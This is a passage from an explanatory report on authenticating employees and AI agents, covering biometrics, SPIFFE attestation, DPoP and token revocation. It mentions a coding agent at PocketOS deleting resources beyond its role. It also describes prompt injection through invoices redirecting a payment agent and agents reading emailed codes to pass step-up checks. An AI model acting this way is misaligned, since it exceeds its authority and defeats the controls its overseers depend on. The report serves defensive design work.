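The typing and mouse checks are again probably not independent, since a bandaged hand affects both. If the mouse check also fails in half the cases where the typing check does, requiring both to fail produces 24,000 false alarms, rather than the 480 expected if the checks were independent.

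Combining the scores before applying a threshold often works better than combining yes-or-no answers, because a strong match on one signal can make up for a slightly weak one on another. Similarly, Li and colleagues judged a single mouse sample impractical for authentication and found that averaging several successive samples reduced errors on all four datasets. Averaging makes the system wait longer before it can act. Adding a different signal helped only modestly against the synthetic phone input in *ActReal*, where attacks on single actions succeeded 77.7% of the time when detectors used touch alone and 71.1% when they used touch and motion together.

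### Fake faces and replaced keys

A face check also has to detect when someone shows the camera a photograph, a mask or a screen playing a video instead of their own face. Liveness tests, which NIST calls presentation attack detection, look for signs that a living person is in front of the camera. In some tests, the person has to turn their head or follow a moving shape. Others analyse depth, skin texture or reflected light and don't require the person to do anything. NIST requires liveness testing for face recognition and recommends that a system accept fewer than 7% of fakes in testing. NIST doesn't allow voice comparison.

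An attacker may also bypass the camera by using software that poses as a webcam to feed recorded or generated video directly into the verification program. This is called an injection attack. The liveness test then has no screen edge or paper texture to detect, and a real-time deepfake may turn its head when asked. The defence is to verify that the video came from a genuine sensor, for example with a camera that authenticates itself or with attestation, which is signed evidence about the device and its software.

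NIST recommends checking the integrity of the sensor and the device, and requires authenticating one or the other if a central server compares the faces. The 7% figure covers fakes shown to a camera, so a company can learn little about injected video from a good result on that test. An ordinary video meeting usually has neither protection, and the Arup employee could rely only on familiar faces and voices.

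Attackers who can't pass a recheck may instead claim to have lost their security key. NIST describes recovery as the weak point in many authentication systems, partly because companies save money by using less secure backup methods. For an AAL2 account, the guidelines require one of the following:

- two recovery codes obtained by different methods, such as one saved at enrolment and one sent to a registered address;
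- one recovery code and an authenticator that already belongs to the account;
- repeated identity proofing, in which the person again shows the evidence that linked the account to them.

A code sent by text message must expire within 10 minutes, and one sent by email within 24 hours. The company must also notify the account holder of every recovery so that the real employee can object. A caller who offered no proof, as Clorox alleges happened at its help desk, would fail all three options.

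The strictest account recovery rule applies to AAL3 accounts whose holders originally proved their identity in person. The claimant's biometric must match a sample that the organisation collected at that meeting. Like continuous authentication, this check can't detect a worker who was hired under a stolen identity and enrolled their own face.

### Constant checking or selective checking

Constant checking is meant to catch takeovers that happen between logins. Palmetshofer and colleagues point out that anyone who picks up an unlocked device can use it without facing another check. When it works, background monitoring could catch this without interrupting the real owner. A step-up prompt, by contrast, appears only if the intruder tries an action the company chose to protect.

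NIST argues against repeatedly asking people for credentials. People who constantly have to authenticate find workarounds, such as software that remembers the PIN, and then a successful login no longer shows that the person was present or intended to log in. NIST's guidelines also list "authentication fatigue" as an attack, in which someone sends repeated requests until the user approves one to make them stop. Frequent legitimate prompts probably make this attack easier, because employees get used to approving them.

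Background monitoring avoids this objection only if false alarms are rare, because each one triggers another prompt. At the measured error rates, the employee might get dozens of prompts a day. Selective checking works better when most of the possible damage depends on a few recognisable actions, such as paying a new supplier or resetting a colleague's password.

An intruder who copies customer records a page at a time may never do anything that looks risky on its own. A limit on how many records a session can export would address this more directly than measuring how the employee types, and would generate less personal data.

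The privacy objection is strongest for cameras, because a face check every second may record a family member, a colleague or the inside of a home. Typing data can also be sensitive, because typing can change with injury, tiredness or illness, and the same records show when someone has stopped working. An employer who collects them for security may be tempted to use them to judge productivity. In December 2024 the French data protection authority fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring of its staff, including software that counted periods without keyboard or mouse activity as idle time.

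European law is fairly strict about this. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, biometric data can include behavioural characteristics, and an employer needs a special justification to use such data to identify people. Consent is usually a weak basis, because regulators doubt that employees are free to refuse. The UK has similar rules, and in February 2024 its Information Commissioner's Office ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff. It found that the company hadn't shown why it couldn't use less intrusive methods, such as ID cards. A security purpose might be easier to defend than timekeeping, but the employer would still have to explain why a timer and a security key weren't enough.

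US law varies by state. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a written release before a company collects fingerprints or face geometry, but an employer may make signing the release a condition of employment. The Act's list of biometric identifiers doesn't include typing rhythm or mouse movement.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that much of this depends on design. Software can compare the signals on the employee's device, delete the raw data and send the company only a warning. A company can also bar managers from seeing the results and give employees another way to authenticate. NIST recommends comparing biometrics locally when they are used for authentication, and it requires a non-biometric alternative. For session monitoring, it requires a privacy risk assessment that covers how the data is collected and stored. It also considers consent appropriate only when people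 can reasonably be expected to understand and accept the risk.

These measures address the objection about stored data better than the objection about unequal treatment. An employee with a tremor may still have to prove their identity far more often than a colleague, and may have to disclose a medical condition to stop the extra checks. Timers and selective step-up checks therefore look like the better default for ordinary office work. Continuous signals are easier to justify on shared or exposed devices, where someone else could realistically take over, and where the user can respond to an alarm by quickly touching a key.

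### When an agent is using the employee's computer

Suppose the accounts employee lets the invoice agent operate the browser on their laptop while they sit beside it, reading. A face check passes because the employee is there. If the company takes this as proof that the employee is making the payments, the check makes the company's records less accurate.

Typing and mouse signals may reveal the agent. *FP-Agent* (2026) measured an average of about 120 milliseconds between keystrokes for humans, and less than 10 milliseconds for each of the four browsing agents with a recorded figure. Key hold times differed less. ChatGPT Agent held keys down for about 67 milliseconds on average, compared with 97 for humans.

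Existing detectors often have no category for AI agents. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. Of four detectors trained to separate humans from conventional bots, three classified 39.1%, 34.5% and 30.0% of the agent sessions as human, and the fourth classified none as human. Detectors retrained with "agent" as a third category found every agent session, even when the agent replayed real human cursor movements.

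That result may not extend to all agents or to office work. The detectors picked up traces of Playwright, the browser control tool, which doesn't produce the stream of raw movements that a physical mouse does. Many current agents use Playwright or a similar tool, but an agent that sends input through the operating system might not leave the same traces. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, which is rather different from office work.

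Even a perfect detector would show only that software produced the input, not whether the employee had asked it to. If the company locks the session whenever an agent takes over the keyboard, employees can't have agents work in their sessions. If it sets the monitor to ignore automated input, the monitor will also ignore input from an attacker's software.

Agents also interfere with the simpler checks. An application that counts any click as activity will keep resetting the inactivity timeout while the agent works, even if the employee has gone home. Step-up authentication is stronger if it requires a physical touch, which the agent can't supply. A code sent by email is much weaker because an agent with access to the employee's inbox may be able to read and enter it.

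If the employee touches the key, the agent can use the new token in the same browser, and the payment will look like the employee's own, just as it would with a shared password. To attribute the payment correctly, the payment service needs separate evidence of which agent sent the order.

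## Establishing which agent is running

Modern systems have the machine and operating system confirm the payment agent's identity, since they can already detect which programs are running. If the company instead gave the agent its own password or key, the agent would have to store it somewhere, and anyone who found it could pose as the agent. An encrypted vault doesn't solve this, because the agent would need a second secret to open it.

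SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is the most widely used standard for establishing which agent is running. It defines how to name a running program, what its identity document looks like, and how the program requests one. SPIRE is open-source software that implements the standard.

### How SPIRE issues an identity

The payment agent's SPIFFE name might be `spiffe://company.example/finance/payment-agent`. The first part is the trust domain, a group of systems that rely on the same signing authority. SPIRE consists of a central server, which signs identity documents, and a helper program on each machine. (SPIRE's manuals call the helper an "agent", but it contains no AI.)

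An administrator first registers the payment agent on the server. The entry gives its name, the machines it may run on and the attributes that identify it, such as its user account or its container image, the packaged copy of its software. The process then runs as follows:

1. Node attestation: when the helper starts on a machine, it sends the server evidence of which machine this is. On Amazon's cloud, the evidence can be a description of the machine signed by Amazon. The server checks it, issues the helper a certificate and sends it the entries for programs that may run there.
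2. Workload attestation: the payment agent starts and asks the helper for an identity over a local connection, without presenting any secret. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, looks up its attributes and compares them with the entries.
3. Issue: if an entry matches, the agent receives a private key and a certificate that links its name to that key. The helper generates the key, and the server signs the certificate.
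4. Use: the agent connects to the payment service through mutual TLS, a form of web encryption in which both sides present certificates and prove that they hold the matching keys.
5. Renewal: a certificate lasts one hour by default, and the helper replaces both certificate and key about halfway through. If the administrator has deleted the entry, the helper stops renewing them.

A thief who copies the key from the agent's memory can use it for an hour at most. SPIFFE also defines a token for cases where mutual TLS is impractical. SPIRE's tokens last five minutes by default, but they are bearer tokens, so a thief can use one until it expires.

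A program normally keeps its connection to the helper open and receives new certificates through it. SPIRE checks the program's attributes when that connection opens, but not at each renewal. A new certificate therefore shows that the registration is still in place, but is little evidence of what the program has done since it started.

### WIMSE and requests that pass through a gateway

Mutual TLS identifies the two ends of one connection. In many companies, a gateway terminates the agent's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the payment service, which receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's.

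WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), an IETF working group, is developing a way to attach proof of the agent's identity to the request itself. The agent sends a signed token containing its name and public key, along with a short-lived proof that is specific to the recipient and signed with the matching private key. The payment service can check both, however many gateways the request has passed through, and someone who steals only the token can't use it.

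This proof doesn't cover the contents of the request, so a compromised gateway could still change the amount. Another WIMSE method addresses this by having the agent sign selected parts of the message, which can include a fingerprint of the payment order.

NIST recommends SPIFFE and OAuth as starting points for enterprise agents and called WIMSE an emerging standard in August 2026. Adoption may be the harder part. In its March 2026 comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains the OpenID Connect login standard, describes a mismatch between the detailed answers agents and their users expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place.

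### Hardware roots of trust

SPIRE's helper relies on the operating system for information about running programs, and an intruder who controls the operating system can falsify that information. A hardware root of trust is a component that produces evidence the software above it can't forge. Many computers have one called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip with a private key that never leaves it.

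As the computer starts, each piece of software measures the next before running it. The chip keeps the running result in a register, which software can't set directly and can only extend:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(c)).$$

Here $c$ is the next piece of software, $H$ is a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint, and $\|$ joins two values. If anyone has altered a component, the final value will differ from the expected one. To check the register, a server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it together with the register's value, so an intruder can't replay an old report. SPIRE can use a TPM in this way for node attestation.

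Confidential computing goes further by encrypting a program's memory, which keeps even the cloud provider's administrators from reading it. The processor then signs a report of what software it loaded. But in October 2025 an attack called TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract these signing keys from recent Intel machines, which made it possible to forge reports. On AMD machines, the attack extracted secret keys from software running in encrypted memory. It requires physical access to the machine, so it is a greater worry in a building the company doesn't control.

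Hardware can also protect the signing authority. *GenAI Security* (Alvarez, 2026) proposes using a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for keeping keys, to anchor a chain of signatures over every model, file and action. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes Nvidia's new Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines software controls on agents with optional hardware monitoring. NIST notes that many people expect hardware roots of trust to benefit agents in the cloud more than agents on employees' own computers.

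### When is it still the same agent?

If the invoice agent's language model changes, the agent may treat a disputed bill differently even though its name and container image are the same. If an outside provider runs the model, the company's attestation covers only the program that calls it. The company can usually request a specific version of the model, but it has to trust the provider to supply that version.

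Attestation can detect changes to the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) only in some designs. Editing a prompt that is part of the container image changes the image's fingerprint, but editing one that the agent loads from a database at startup does not.

Tools can change even later. Under the Model Context Protocol, an agent can get its list of tools from a separate server while it is working, and whoever runs that server can add a tool without changing the agent. A reader commenting on NIST's August post noted that the agent's key stays the same when its tools change mid-run.

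A company can handle the first three kinds of change by separating the agent's name from its configuration. The name stays the same, so the logs for March and June refer to the same invoice agent. The company also records a fingerprint of the approved model version, prompt and tool definitions, and withholds the agent's credentials if the current configuration doesn't match. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt changes the fingerprint, just as adding a tool that makes payments does, so somebody still has to judge whether the change matters.

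Memory doesn't fit this scheme, because an agent that keeps notes between tasks changes with every invoice it reads. A company can keep earlier versions of the memory and restrict who may write to it, but it can't sensibly approve a new agent after each invoice.

Booth and colleagues ask how agent systems differ from microservices, the small cooperating programs for which companies often use SPIFFE. One difference is memory. Copies of a microservice are usually interchangeable, so they typically share one name. Two copies of the invoice agent may start out identical but behave differently a few hours later because they have read different invoices.

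Some specialists therefore think SPIFFE is a poor fit for agents. *1Password CTO*, a pseudonymous blog post by The Nexus Guard, reports that Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, called this use a "square peg into a round hole". Her company is developing its own architecture for agent identity, which it intends to work with existing systems. In *NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026), Wang and two colleagues argue that agent identity is a set of problems that includes identification, attestation, enrolment and authentication. SPIFFE handles attestation and authentication fairly well, but it leaves a company to decide what should have its own identity, which is the step where agents cause the most difficulty.

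### Product, deployment, user or task

A company could give one identity to the invoice agent as a product, or a separate one to each deployment, user or task. The choice determines how precisely the company can trace an action and how much work it interrupts when it revokes an identity.

| One identity for each | What the log identifies | What stops if the company revokes it |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The invoice agent, wherever it runs | Every copy in the company |
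| Deployment | The accounts department's copy | That copy, for everyone who uses it |
| User | The copy working for one employee | All the work it does for that employee |
| Task | One review of the supplier invoices | That review only |

An identity for the whole product is too coarse to show who caused a bad payment, but it is valuable in an emergency. When attackers had Drift's tokens, Salesloft and Salesforce needed to cut off the whole product at once. An identity for each deployment lets a company stop the accounts department's copy while the purchasing department's copy keeps running.

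Giving agents a separate identity for each user makes it easy to shut down an agent when an employee leaves. In another comment under NIST's post, the software company Atsign describes a version of this in which each agent creates its own key on the machine where it runs and gets a name under the person or role it works for. The log then shows whether Alice or her agent acted. Separate identities for each user work less well for shared agents. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may act for several principals within a single task, in which case no single user's name is the right one.

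Giving each task its own identity is the most precise option. If one invoice contains a prompt injection, the company can cancel that review without affecting anyone else's work. But this creates many identities. If 200 employees each start 20 tasks a day, the company creates 4,000 identities a day, or a million in a working year of 250 days. Patterns also become harder to see. An agent that overpays by $50 in every task looks harmless if each log entry appears to come from a different agent.

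Nested names provide most of the benefits of naming an agent by product, deployment or task. For example, `spiffe://company.example/invoice-agent/accounts/task-7f3a` identifies all three, so services can refuse one task or everything under `invoice-agent`. It is better to record the user separately, in the evidence of whom the agent is acting for, because one task may serve several people.

### Registries and human owners

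A registry lists the company's agents and who is responsible for each one. A useful entry would contain the agent's identifier, purpose, approved configuration, owner and next review date.

Vendors largely agree that the owner should be a named person. SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026), which summarizes discussions at a conference held by the identity company SailPoint, lists a human owner for each agent among the next steps. Entrust's *Agentic AI Reference Architecture* also calls for one, along with hardware-backed identities and short-lived, revocable credentials. SailPoint and Entrust both sell identity products, but the advice is sensible because someone has to know whether the invoice agent is safe to switch off when it pays the wrong supplier at midnight.

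The name of an agent's owner is less useful after the owner changes jobs. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a service for managing agents' identities, records a human sponsor for an agent and can pass the role to the sponsor's manager when the sponsor leaves. A manager who inherits 300 agents this way is formally accountable for them but probably can't explain what most of them do.

How complete a registry is also depends on how well the company can enforce it. If SPIRE issues identities only to programs in the registry, and the payment service accepts no other credentials, an unregistered agent can't make payments under its own name, but it could still work under an employee's account.

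### Agents that last for seconds

Suppose the invoice agent starts 40 helper agents, one for each invoice, and discards each after ten seconds. Nobody can approve these individually. The company can instead approve a template in advance, with an owner, a purpose and a maximum set of permissions that every helper inherits. Microsoft's service calls these templates blueprints, and disabling a blueprint blocks all the identities made from it.

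SPIRE can support this if the template is already registered. Registering each helper separately would be too slow, because SPIRE's program on each machine checks for new entries only about every five seconds by default. A one-hour certificate is also far too long for an agent that runs for ten seconds, because a copied key would remain usable for more than 59 minutes after the agent stopped.

A harder problem is that the 40 helpers may not be separate programs. Agent software often runs several agents inside one process, each with its own conversation with the model. The operating system treats them as one process, so SPIRE gives them all the same identity. The parent program can label each helper's requests, but the payment service then has to trust those labels, and an attacker who misleads the parent could cause it to apply the wrong ones.

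The company also has to keep a helper's record after the helper no longer exists. If a supplier disputes a payment six months later, the log needs to include the template, configuration and parent agent involved.

There is little disagreement about short-lived credentials. In March 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group within the standards body OASIS Open, published *Agentic Identity and Access Management*, which recommends giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity bound to claims that others can verify. NIST gave similar advice in August, and Booth and three colleagues published NIST's design tenets for agent identity systems two months later.

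### What attestation can show

Good attestation lets the payment service conclude that a particular piece of software is running on a particular machine. That rules out a common kind of theft, in which someone copies a key from a configuration file and uses it from their own computer.

The attributes that the administrator chooses determine how precisely an entry identifies the software. An entry that requires an exact container image identifies one version of the program. A looser entry may accept any program that runs in the finance section of the company's systems under the payment agent's service account. Any engineer with permission to install software there can then install a program that SPIRE will identify as the payment agent.

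Coding agents create another gap. A coding agent might download a script and run it inside its own container, which leaves the image the company approved unchanged. If the entry identifies programs by their container, the script matches too and can ask SPIRE's helper for its own copy of the identity.

Another limit is that an administrator with full control of a machine can usually take the keys of every program on it, unless confidential computing protects them. In a comment on NIST's August post, the security company Hushmesh argues that an agent inherits all such dependencies, including its operators, infrastructure and key management. Another company that accepts the agent's identity therefore trusts all of these too. Hushmesh is right about the dependencies, but they don't require its proposed solution, a new architecture to replace existing identity systems.

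None of this evidence concerns the agent's behaviour. At PocketOS, perfect attestation would have correctly shown that the genuine coding agent was running in the staging environment. If Railway had accepted the token only from the program that managed web domains, attestation might have prevented the deletion by helping Railway enforce that restriction, but it still would have revealed nothing about the agent's judgement.

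Attestation also can't show whether an agent has been misled. When the invoice agent reads an invoice containing a prompt injection, its code, machine and key stay the same. Alvarez's design includes the rule "nothing enters context unsigned", meaning the agent should read only material with a valid signature. This would work well for the company's own prompts and tool descriptions, but a supplier's signature on an invoice shows who sent it, not whether its text is harmless.

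Knowing the origin of an agent's prompts and data still helps. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary of the NIST project by the law firm Hogan Lovells, mentions tracking that origin so that a company can consider it when assessing the agent's actions. The payment service could then treat an order more cautiously if the agent had just read a document from an unknown sender.

### Assurance levels for agents

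A service that receives a request from an agent might want a simple measure of how strongly the agent has proved its identity. To provide one, the digital identity company Spruce Systems (2026), in its response to NIST, recommends borrowing heavily from the three authentication levels for people and developing an "agent-native methodology" that maps to them. Agents would authenticate using cryptography in government-validated modules, the organisation that owns the agent would manage its keys centrally, and the agent would be clearly linked to a human where the situation requires it.

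Some of the assurance scale for people applies easily to agents. AAL3 requires a key that nobody can copy from its hardware, and an agent's key can meet the same condition. A scale for agents might start with a shared static key, move up to a short-lived key issued after workload attestation, and end with a hardware-protected key on a machine that has proved what software it started.

The rest transfers poorly to agents because the human levels are designed around human weaknesses. Two factors help a person because a thief has to steal both, such as a password and a phone. An agent would probably keep both factors in the same memory, where one break-in would expose them together. The 15-minute inactivity limit exists because people walk away from their desks, which programs don't do. A program can also renew its certificate every few minutes, whereas a person would tire of such frequent prompts.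 A required touch on a security key shows that a person is present, and there is no equivalent for an agent running unattended.

Identity proofing links a new account to a real person. For an agent, the nearest equivalent would establish who built it, who approved its configuration and who answers for it. A company could protect an agent's key very well and still not know who installed the agent, so a single level for authentication and identity proofing would hide an important weakness. NIST already grades the two separately for people, and an agent scale would need at least the same separation.

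Services may also read too much into a high level. An accounts employee who passes a strong login in the morning usually has much the same aims in the afternoon. But the invoice agent could reach the highest level at 9:00, read a malicious invoice at 9:05, and then present the same proof with an order to pay the wrong supplier.

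## Keeping access current between checks

After the payment agent proves its identity, it makes most of its requests with an access token. The token reflects a decision that the company's authorization server, which issues tokens, made minutes or hours earlier. Since then, a thief may have copied the token, or the employee behind it may have left the company. The company can bind the token to a secret key, make it expire soon and work in only one place, or send alerts to the services that accept it. Binding protects only against theft, while short lifetimes and alerts also help after changes such as the employee's departure.

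### Binding a token to a key with DPoP

DPoP, or Demonstrating Proof of Possession, is one way of making sender-constrained tokens. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) standardised it in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession*, also known as RFC 9449. When the payment agent uses it to send an order, the exchange runs like this:

1. The agent generates a private key and a matching public key, and keeps the private one to itself.
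2. It asks the authorization server for a token and attaches a proof, which is a short message signed with the private key. The proof contains the public key, the method and address of the request, the time and a random identifier.
3. The authorization server checks the signature and issues a token containing a thumbprint, or hash, of the public key. It signs the token, so nobody can change the thumbprint later.
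4. The agent sends the order to the payment service with the token and a new proof. This proof contains the same public key, the method `POST`, the payment service's address, the current time, a new identifier and a hash of the token.
5. The payment service checks both signatures, compares the method and address with the request it actually received, and checks that the time is recent.

Two more comparisons tie the token to the proof. If $T$ is the token, $K$ is the public key in the proof and $H$ is the hash function, the payment service requires

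$$H(K) = \text{thumbprint in the token}, \qquad H(T) = \text{token hash in the proof}.$$

A thief who has copied only the token can't meet both conditions. The thief could sign a proof with a new key pair, but then $H(K)$ wouldn't match the thumbprint. A thief who has also copied an old proof can reuse it only for the same method and address, and only while its timestamp still counts as recent. The standard's suggested limit is seconds or minutes. A service that stores the identifiers of the proofs it has received can refuse the copy even within that time.

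DPoP stops someone who copies a token from a log or database from using it elsewhere. NIST says in its August blog post that DPoP can mitigate many such thefts, for both people and programs. As with WIMSE's basic proof, a compromised gateway could still change the body of the request.

### The alternative: mutual TLS

Campbell, Bradley and colleagues (2020) standardised an older method in RFC 8705, *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*. In this method, the token contains a thumbprint of the agent's certificate, and the payment service compares that thumbprint with the certificate the agent presented when it connected.

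With mutual TLS, the agent proves possession of the key once per connection instead of once per request, which reduces overhead for an agent that makes thousands of calls. The encrypted connection also protects the amount in the payment order in transit. But behind a gateway, the payment service has to rely on the gateway to pass on the agent's certificate, whereas a DPoP proof passes through with the request. DPoP also suits applications that run in a browser, where certificates are awkward for users to install and select.

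Renewing the certificate also stops the token from working, because the thumbprint covers the whole certificate. If SPIRE replaces the payment agent's certificate every half hour, the agent must also get a new token every half hour, even if the old one had hours left. A company that already identifies its agents with SPIFFE might still prefer mutual TLS, because the keys and certificates are in place.

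### When the attacker controls the device or the agent

Both methods depend on the private key staying secret. At PocketOS, a bound token would have been useless to the coding agent unless the matching key was in the same file.

Storing the key in hardware, or in a part of the browser that does not allow export, makes it harder to copy. However, malicious software on the laptop can still obtain signatures and send requests from the laptop for as long as it runs. It could also prepare proofs with future times and use them later from another machine. RFC 9449 lets the service prevent this by requiring each proof to include a fresh, unpredictable value that the service supplies, but this does not stop misuse on the laptop itself.

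Bound tokens are no help against a prompt injection either, because the misled agent signs the proof with its own key.

### Short lifetimes and narrow audiences

It is often difficult for a company to cancel a token immediately when it suspects theft. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, NIST's December 2025 draft guidance (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), explains why by comparing two designs. In a stateful system, applications check with a central server whether a session is still valid, so an administrator can end it there. In a stateless system, the token carries everything the application needs, and the application checks the signature without contacting the issuer. Stateless systems handle large volumes of requests better and work across organisations, but the draft describes cutting off every access token for one user in such a system as "extremely complicated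 if not technically impossible".

The usual compromise is to combine a short-lived access token with a longer-lived refresh token. The payment service checks the access token without contacting the authorization server, while the agent periodically returns to that server to exchange the refresh token for a new access token. If an administrator has withdrawn the agent's access, the server refuses the exchange. The agent can keep working until its last access token expires, so the longest delay between withdrawing access and the agent losing it is the lifetime of an access token.

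The draft also suggests considering the Token Status List, which was then a draft IETF specification. The issuer publishes a compact list showing which tokens it has revoked, and services download a new copy at intervals so they can refuse those tokens before they expire. The delay between revocation and refusal depends on how often each service downloads the list.

One hour is a commonly recommended token lifetime. AARC's *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes*, written for research collaborations and endorsed in March 2026, makes it the default for access tokens that services check offline and advises against going below 15 minutes. SPIRE's five-minute tokens are well below that minimum, probably because a program can fetch a new token in a fraction of a second, while a researcher may need most of an hour to log in and use a service.

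A token's audience is the service the issuer intended it for. Suppose the invoice agent holds a token for the invoice archive and the payment agent holds another for the payment service. A thief who steals the invoice agent's token can read invoices but can't pay them, provided the payment service checks the audience. Audience checks also protect against a dishonest service that tries to use an agent's token elsewhere. To address this danger, the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules require a tool server to accept only tokens issued for it and forbid it from passing an agent's token on to another service.

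An audience can be too broad to limit where a token works. If the company labels every internal service "company systems", each token passes the audience check at all of them. Permissions need narrowing too, because a token that works only at the payment service is still dangerous if it allows payments of any size.

### What NIST finalised in September 2026

NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published the final guidance, Interagency Report 8587, on 15 September 2026. It concerns signed tokens for single sign-on, for access across organisations and for programs calling other programs. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, lists its main rules:

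- Access and identity tokens should last no more than an hour, and services must reject expired ones.
- Every token must name its audience, and services must reject a token that doesn't.
- Nobody may write tokens, or the personal data in them, to logs.
- Organisations should replace the keys that sign tokens at least every 90 days in high-impact systems, and within a year elsewhere.
- In systems of moderate impact and above, signing keys must be in hardware-backed or isolated storage.

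The guidance is voluntary and aimed mainly at federal agencies and their cloud providers, but Galluzzo recommends it to anyone who uses tokens to manage access. According to *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026), the guidance makes the cloud provider responsible for protecting the signing keys and offering security features, and the customer responsible for configuring those features and reviewing permissions. A company could therefore buy a service that supports one-hour tokens and still have tokens that last a week because nobody changed a setting.

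Every protection described so far depends on the signing key. Someone who steals it can sign tokens with any expiry time and audience they choose. They can also insert the thumbprint of their own public key, so that their DPoP proofs are accepted. The guidance cites an attack in which foreign actors forged tokens with a stolen key and took more than 60,000 emails from a single agency.

The 2025 draft was stricter about replacing keys in some cases. It recommended replacing keys within 30 days if a cloud provider shares them among its customers, and within three months if they belong to a single customer. It also covered refresh tokens in more detail. It said a person's refresh token should not last beyond the time when they have to log in again. For programs, which can't log in again in the same sense, it recommended extra safeguards such as registering the device, checking for signs of compromise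 and, where possible, binding the token to a key.

According to Mascellino, the final guidance applies to the signed tokens that AI agents use but excludes the wider risks of agents' access, for which NIST and CISA are still developing guidelines.

### One alert, from a disabled account to a closed session

Expiry times require no communication, but they are set in advance and don't reflect later events. If the accounts employee is dismissed at 14:00 and has a token that lasts until 14:50, the payment service will keep accepting the token until then unless it receives notice of the dismissal.

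The OpenID Shared Signals Framework is a standard way to send alerts between companies' systems. The system that sends an alert is called the transmitter, and the one that gets it is the receiver. Two further specifications define the alerts. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to sessions, credentials and devices, and Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC) covers changes to accounts.

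Before anything happens, the payment service arranges a stream with the identity provider and lists the events it wants. The dismissal then proceeds as follows:

1. At 14:00, an administrator disables the employee's account. The identity provider stops issuing new tokens for it.
2. The identity provider writes a security event token, a signed message that names the sender, the intended receiver, the account and what happened. The RISC event is called `account-disabled`. If the identity provider also ends the employee's session, it can send CAEP's `session-revoked`.
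3. It pushes the message to the payment service over an encrypted connection. In the other permitted arrangement, the payment service regularly asks whether there are new messages.
4. The payment service checks the signature, sender and audience, and acknowledges receipt.
5. It finds the sessions belonging to that account, ends them, and marks the employee's existing tokens as no longer acceptable.
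6. The employee clicks "pay". The payment service refuses, and the accounting application sends the browser back to the identity provider, which refuses the login.

A change to a device works much the same way. Suppose the employee still works for the company but has turned off disk encryption on the laptop. The company's device management system detects this and sends a `device-compliance-change` event, which gives the old status as `compliant` and the new one as `not-compliant`. The payment service might end the session, or it might let the employee read invoices but not pay them until the laptop is compliant again.

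An alert states a fact rather than giving a command, so the service that receives it can choose how to respond. This is practical because the canteen's booking system needn't react to an unencrypted laptop the way the payment service does. But it also means that an acknowledgement shows only that the alert arrived, so the identity provider can't conclude that the session has ended.

Step 5 is harder with agents. When the employee leaves, the payment service should also reconsider the payment agent's tokens, because the agent was acting for that employee. The service can match an alert about the employee's account to those tokens only if they name the employee as well as the agent.

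### Support for the standards, and Microsoft's delays

The OpenID Foundation approved version 1.0 of all three specifications in September 2025, according to McKenna in *Three Properties Identity Must Have in the Agentic Era*. They are now Final Specifications, the foundation's term for finished standards. A paper by experts from Microsoft, Yubico, HYPR, Netflix and Okta recommends using the specifications together with security keys, according to Biometric Update's *New FIDO white paper champions Shared Signals in digital identity security*. Google and Apple use parts of the framework to exchange alerts about accounts. The security company CrowdStrike has since bought SGNL, which specialises in this kind of access control, for $740 million.

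Support varies more than that list suggests. Łaskawiec (2026), in *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*, raised NIST's draft with the developers of Keycloak, a widely used open-source identity server. Alexander Schwartz replied in February that Keycloak could already end sessions and revoke single tokens. He thought a full history of tokens would need a lot of storage, and said there were only "ideas to support shared signals". An alert is also of little use unless the receiving application supports it, and a typical company has hundreds of applications.

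Microsoft has the best-documented large system of this kind. Its continuous access evaluation applies the idea behind CAEP, mainly among its own products, such as Exchange, SharePoint and Teams. These services subscribe to events such as a disabled account, a changed password or an administrator revoking a user's sessions. Microsoft aims for a near real-time response but warns that an event may take up to 15 minutes to take effect. Services enforce rules about network location immediately, because they can check the address on each request. Changes to group membership or access policies can take up to a day, though Microsoft has shortened this for some policy changes. Microsoft also offers a narrower version for programs, at first limited to calls to Microsoft Graph, its general interface for company data.

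Microsoft lets an access token last up to 28 hours, instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, when both the application and the service support these alerts. This makes sense for a dismissed employee, whose account an administrator will disable. But if a token is stolen and nobody notices, a longer-lasting token is worse than an ordinary one-hour token, unless a location rule blocks the thief.

### How many calls a thief can make

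Suppose a thief copies an agent's bearer token as soon as the authorization server issues it and makes two calls a second. If the token lasts 60 minutes, the thief can make up to $2 \times 3{,}600 = 7{,}200$ calls. With a ten-minute token, the maximum is 1,200. If the company notices the theft immediately and its alert takes one minute to take effect, the thief makes 120 calls.

Nobody notices a theft immediately, so the calculation has to include that delay. Let $r$ be the number of calls per second, $L$ the token's remaining lifetime, $d$ the time until somebody notices, and $a$ the time the alert takes to have an effect. The maximum number of calls is

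$$N = r \times \min(L,\ d + a).$$

For two calls a second and a one-minute alert, this gives:

| Time to notice the theft | 60-minute token, no alert | 60-minute token with alert | 10-minute token, no alert | 10-minute token with alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,200 | 120 | 1,200 | 120 |
| 5 minutes | 7,200 | 720 | 1,200 | 720 |
| 30 minutes | 7,200 | 3,720 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 1 day | 7,200 | 7,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

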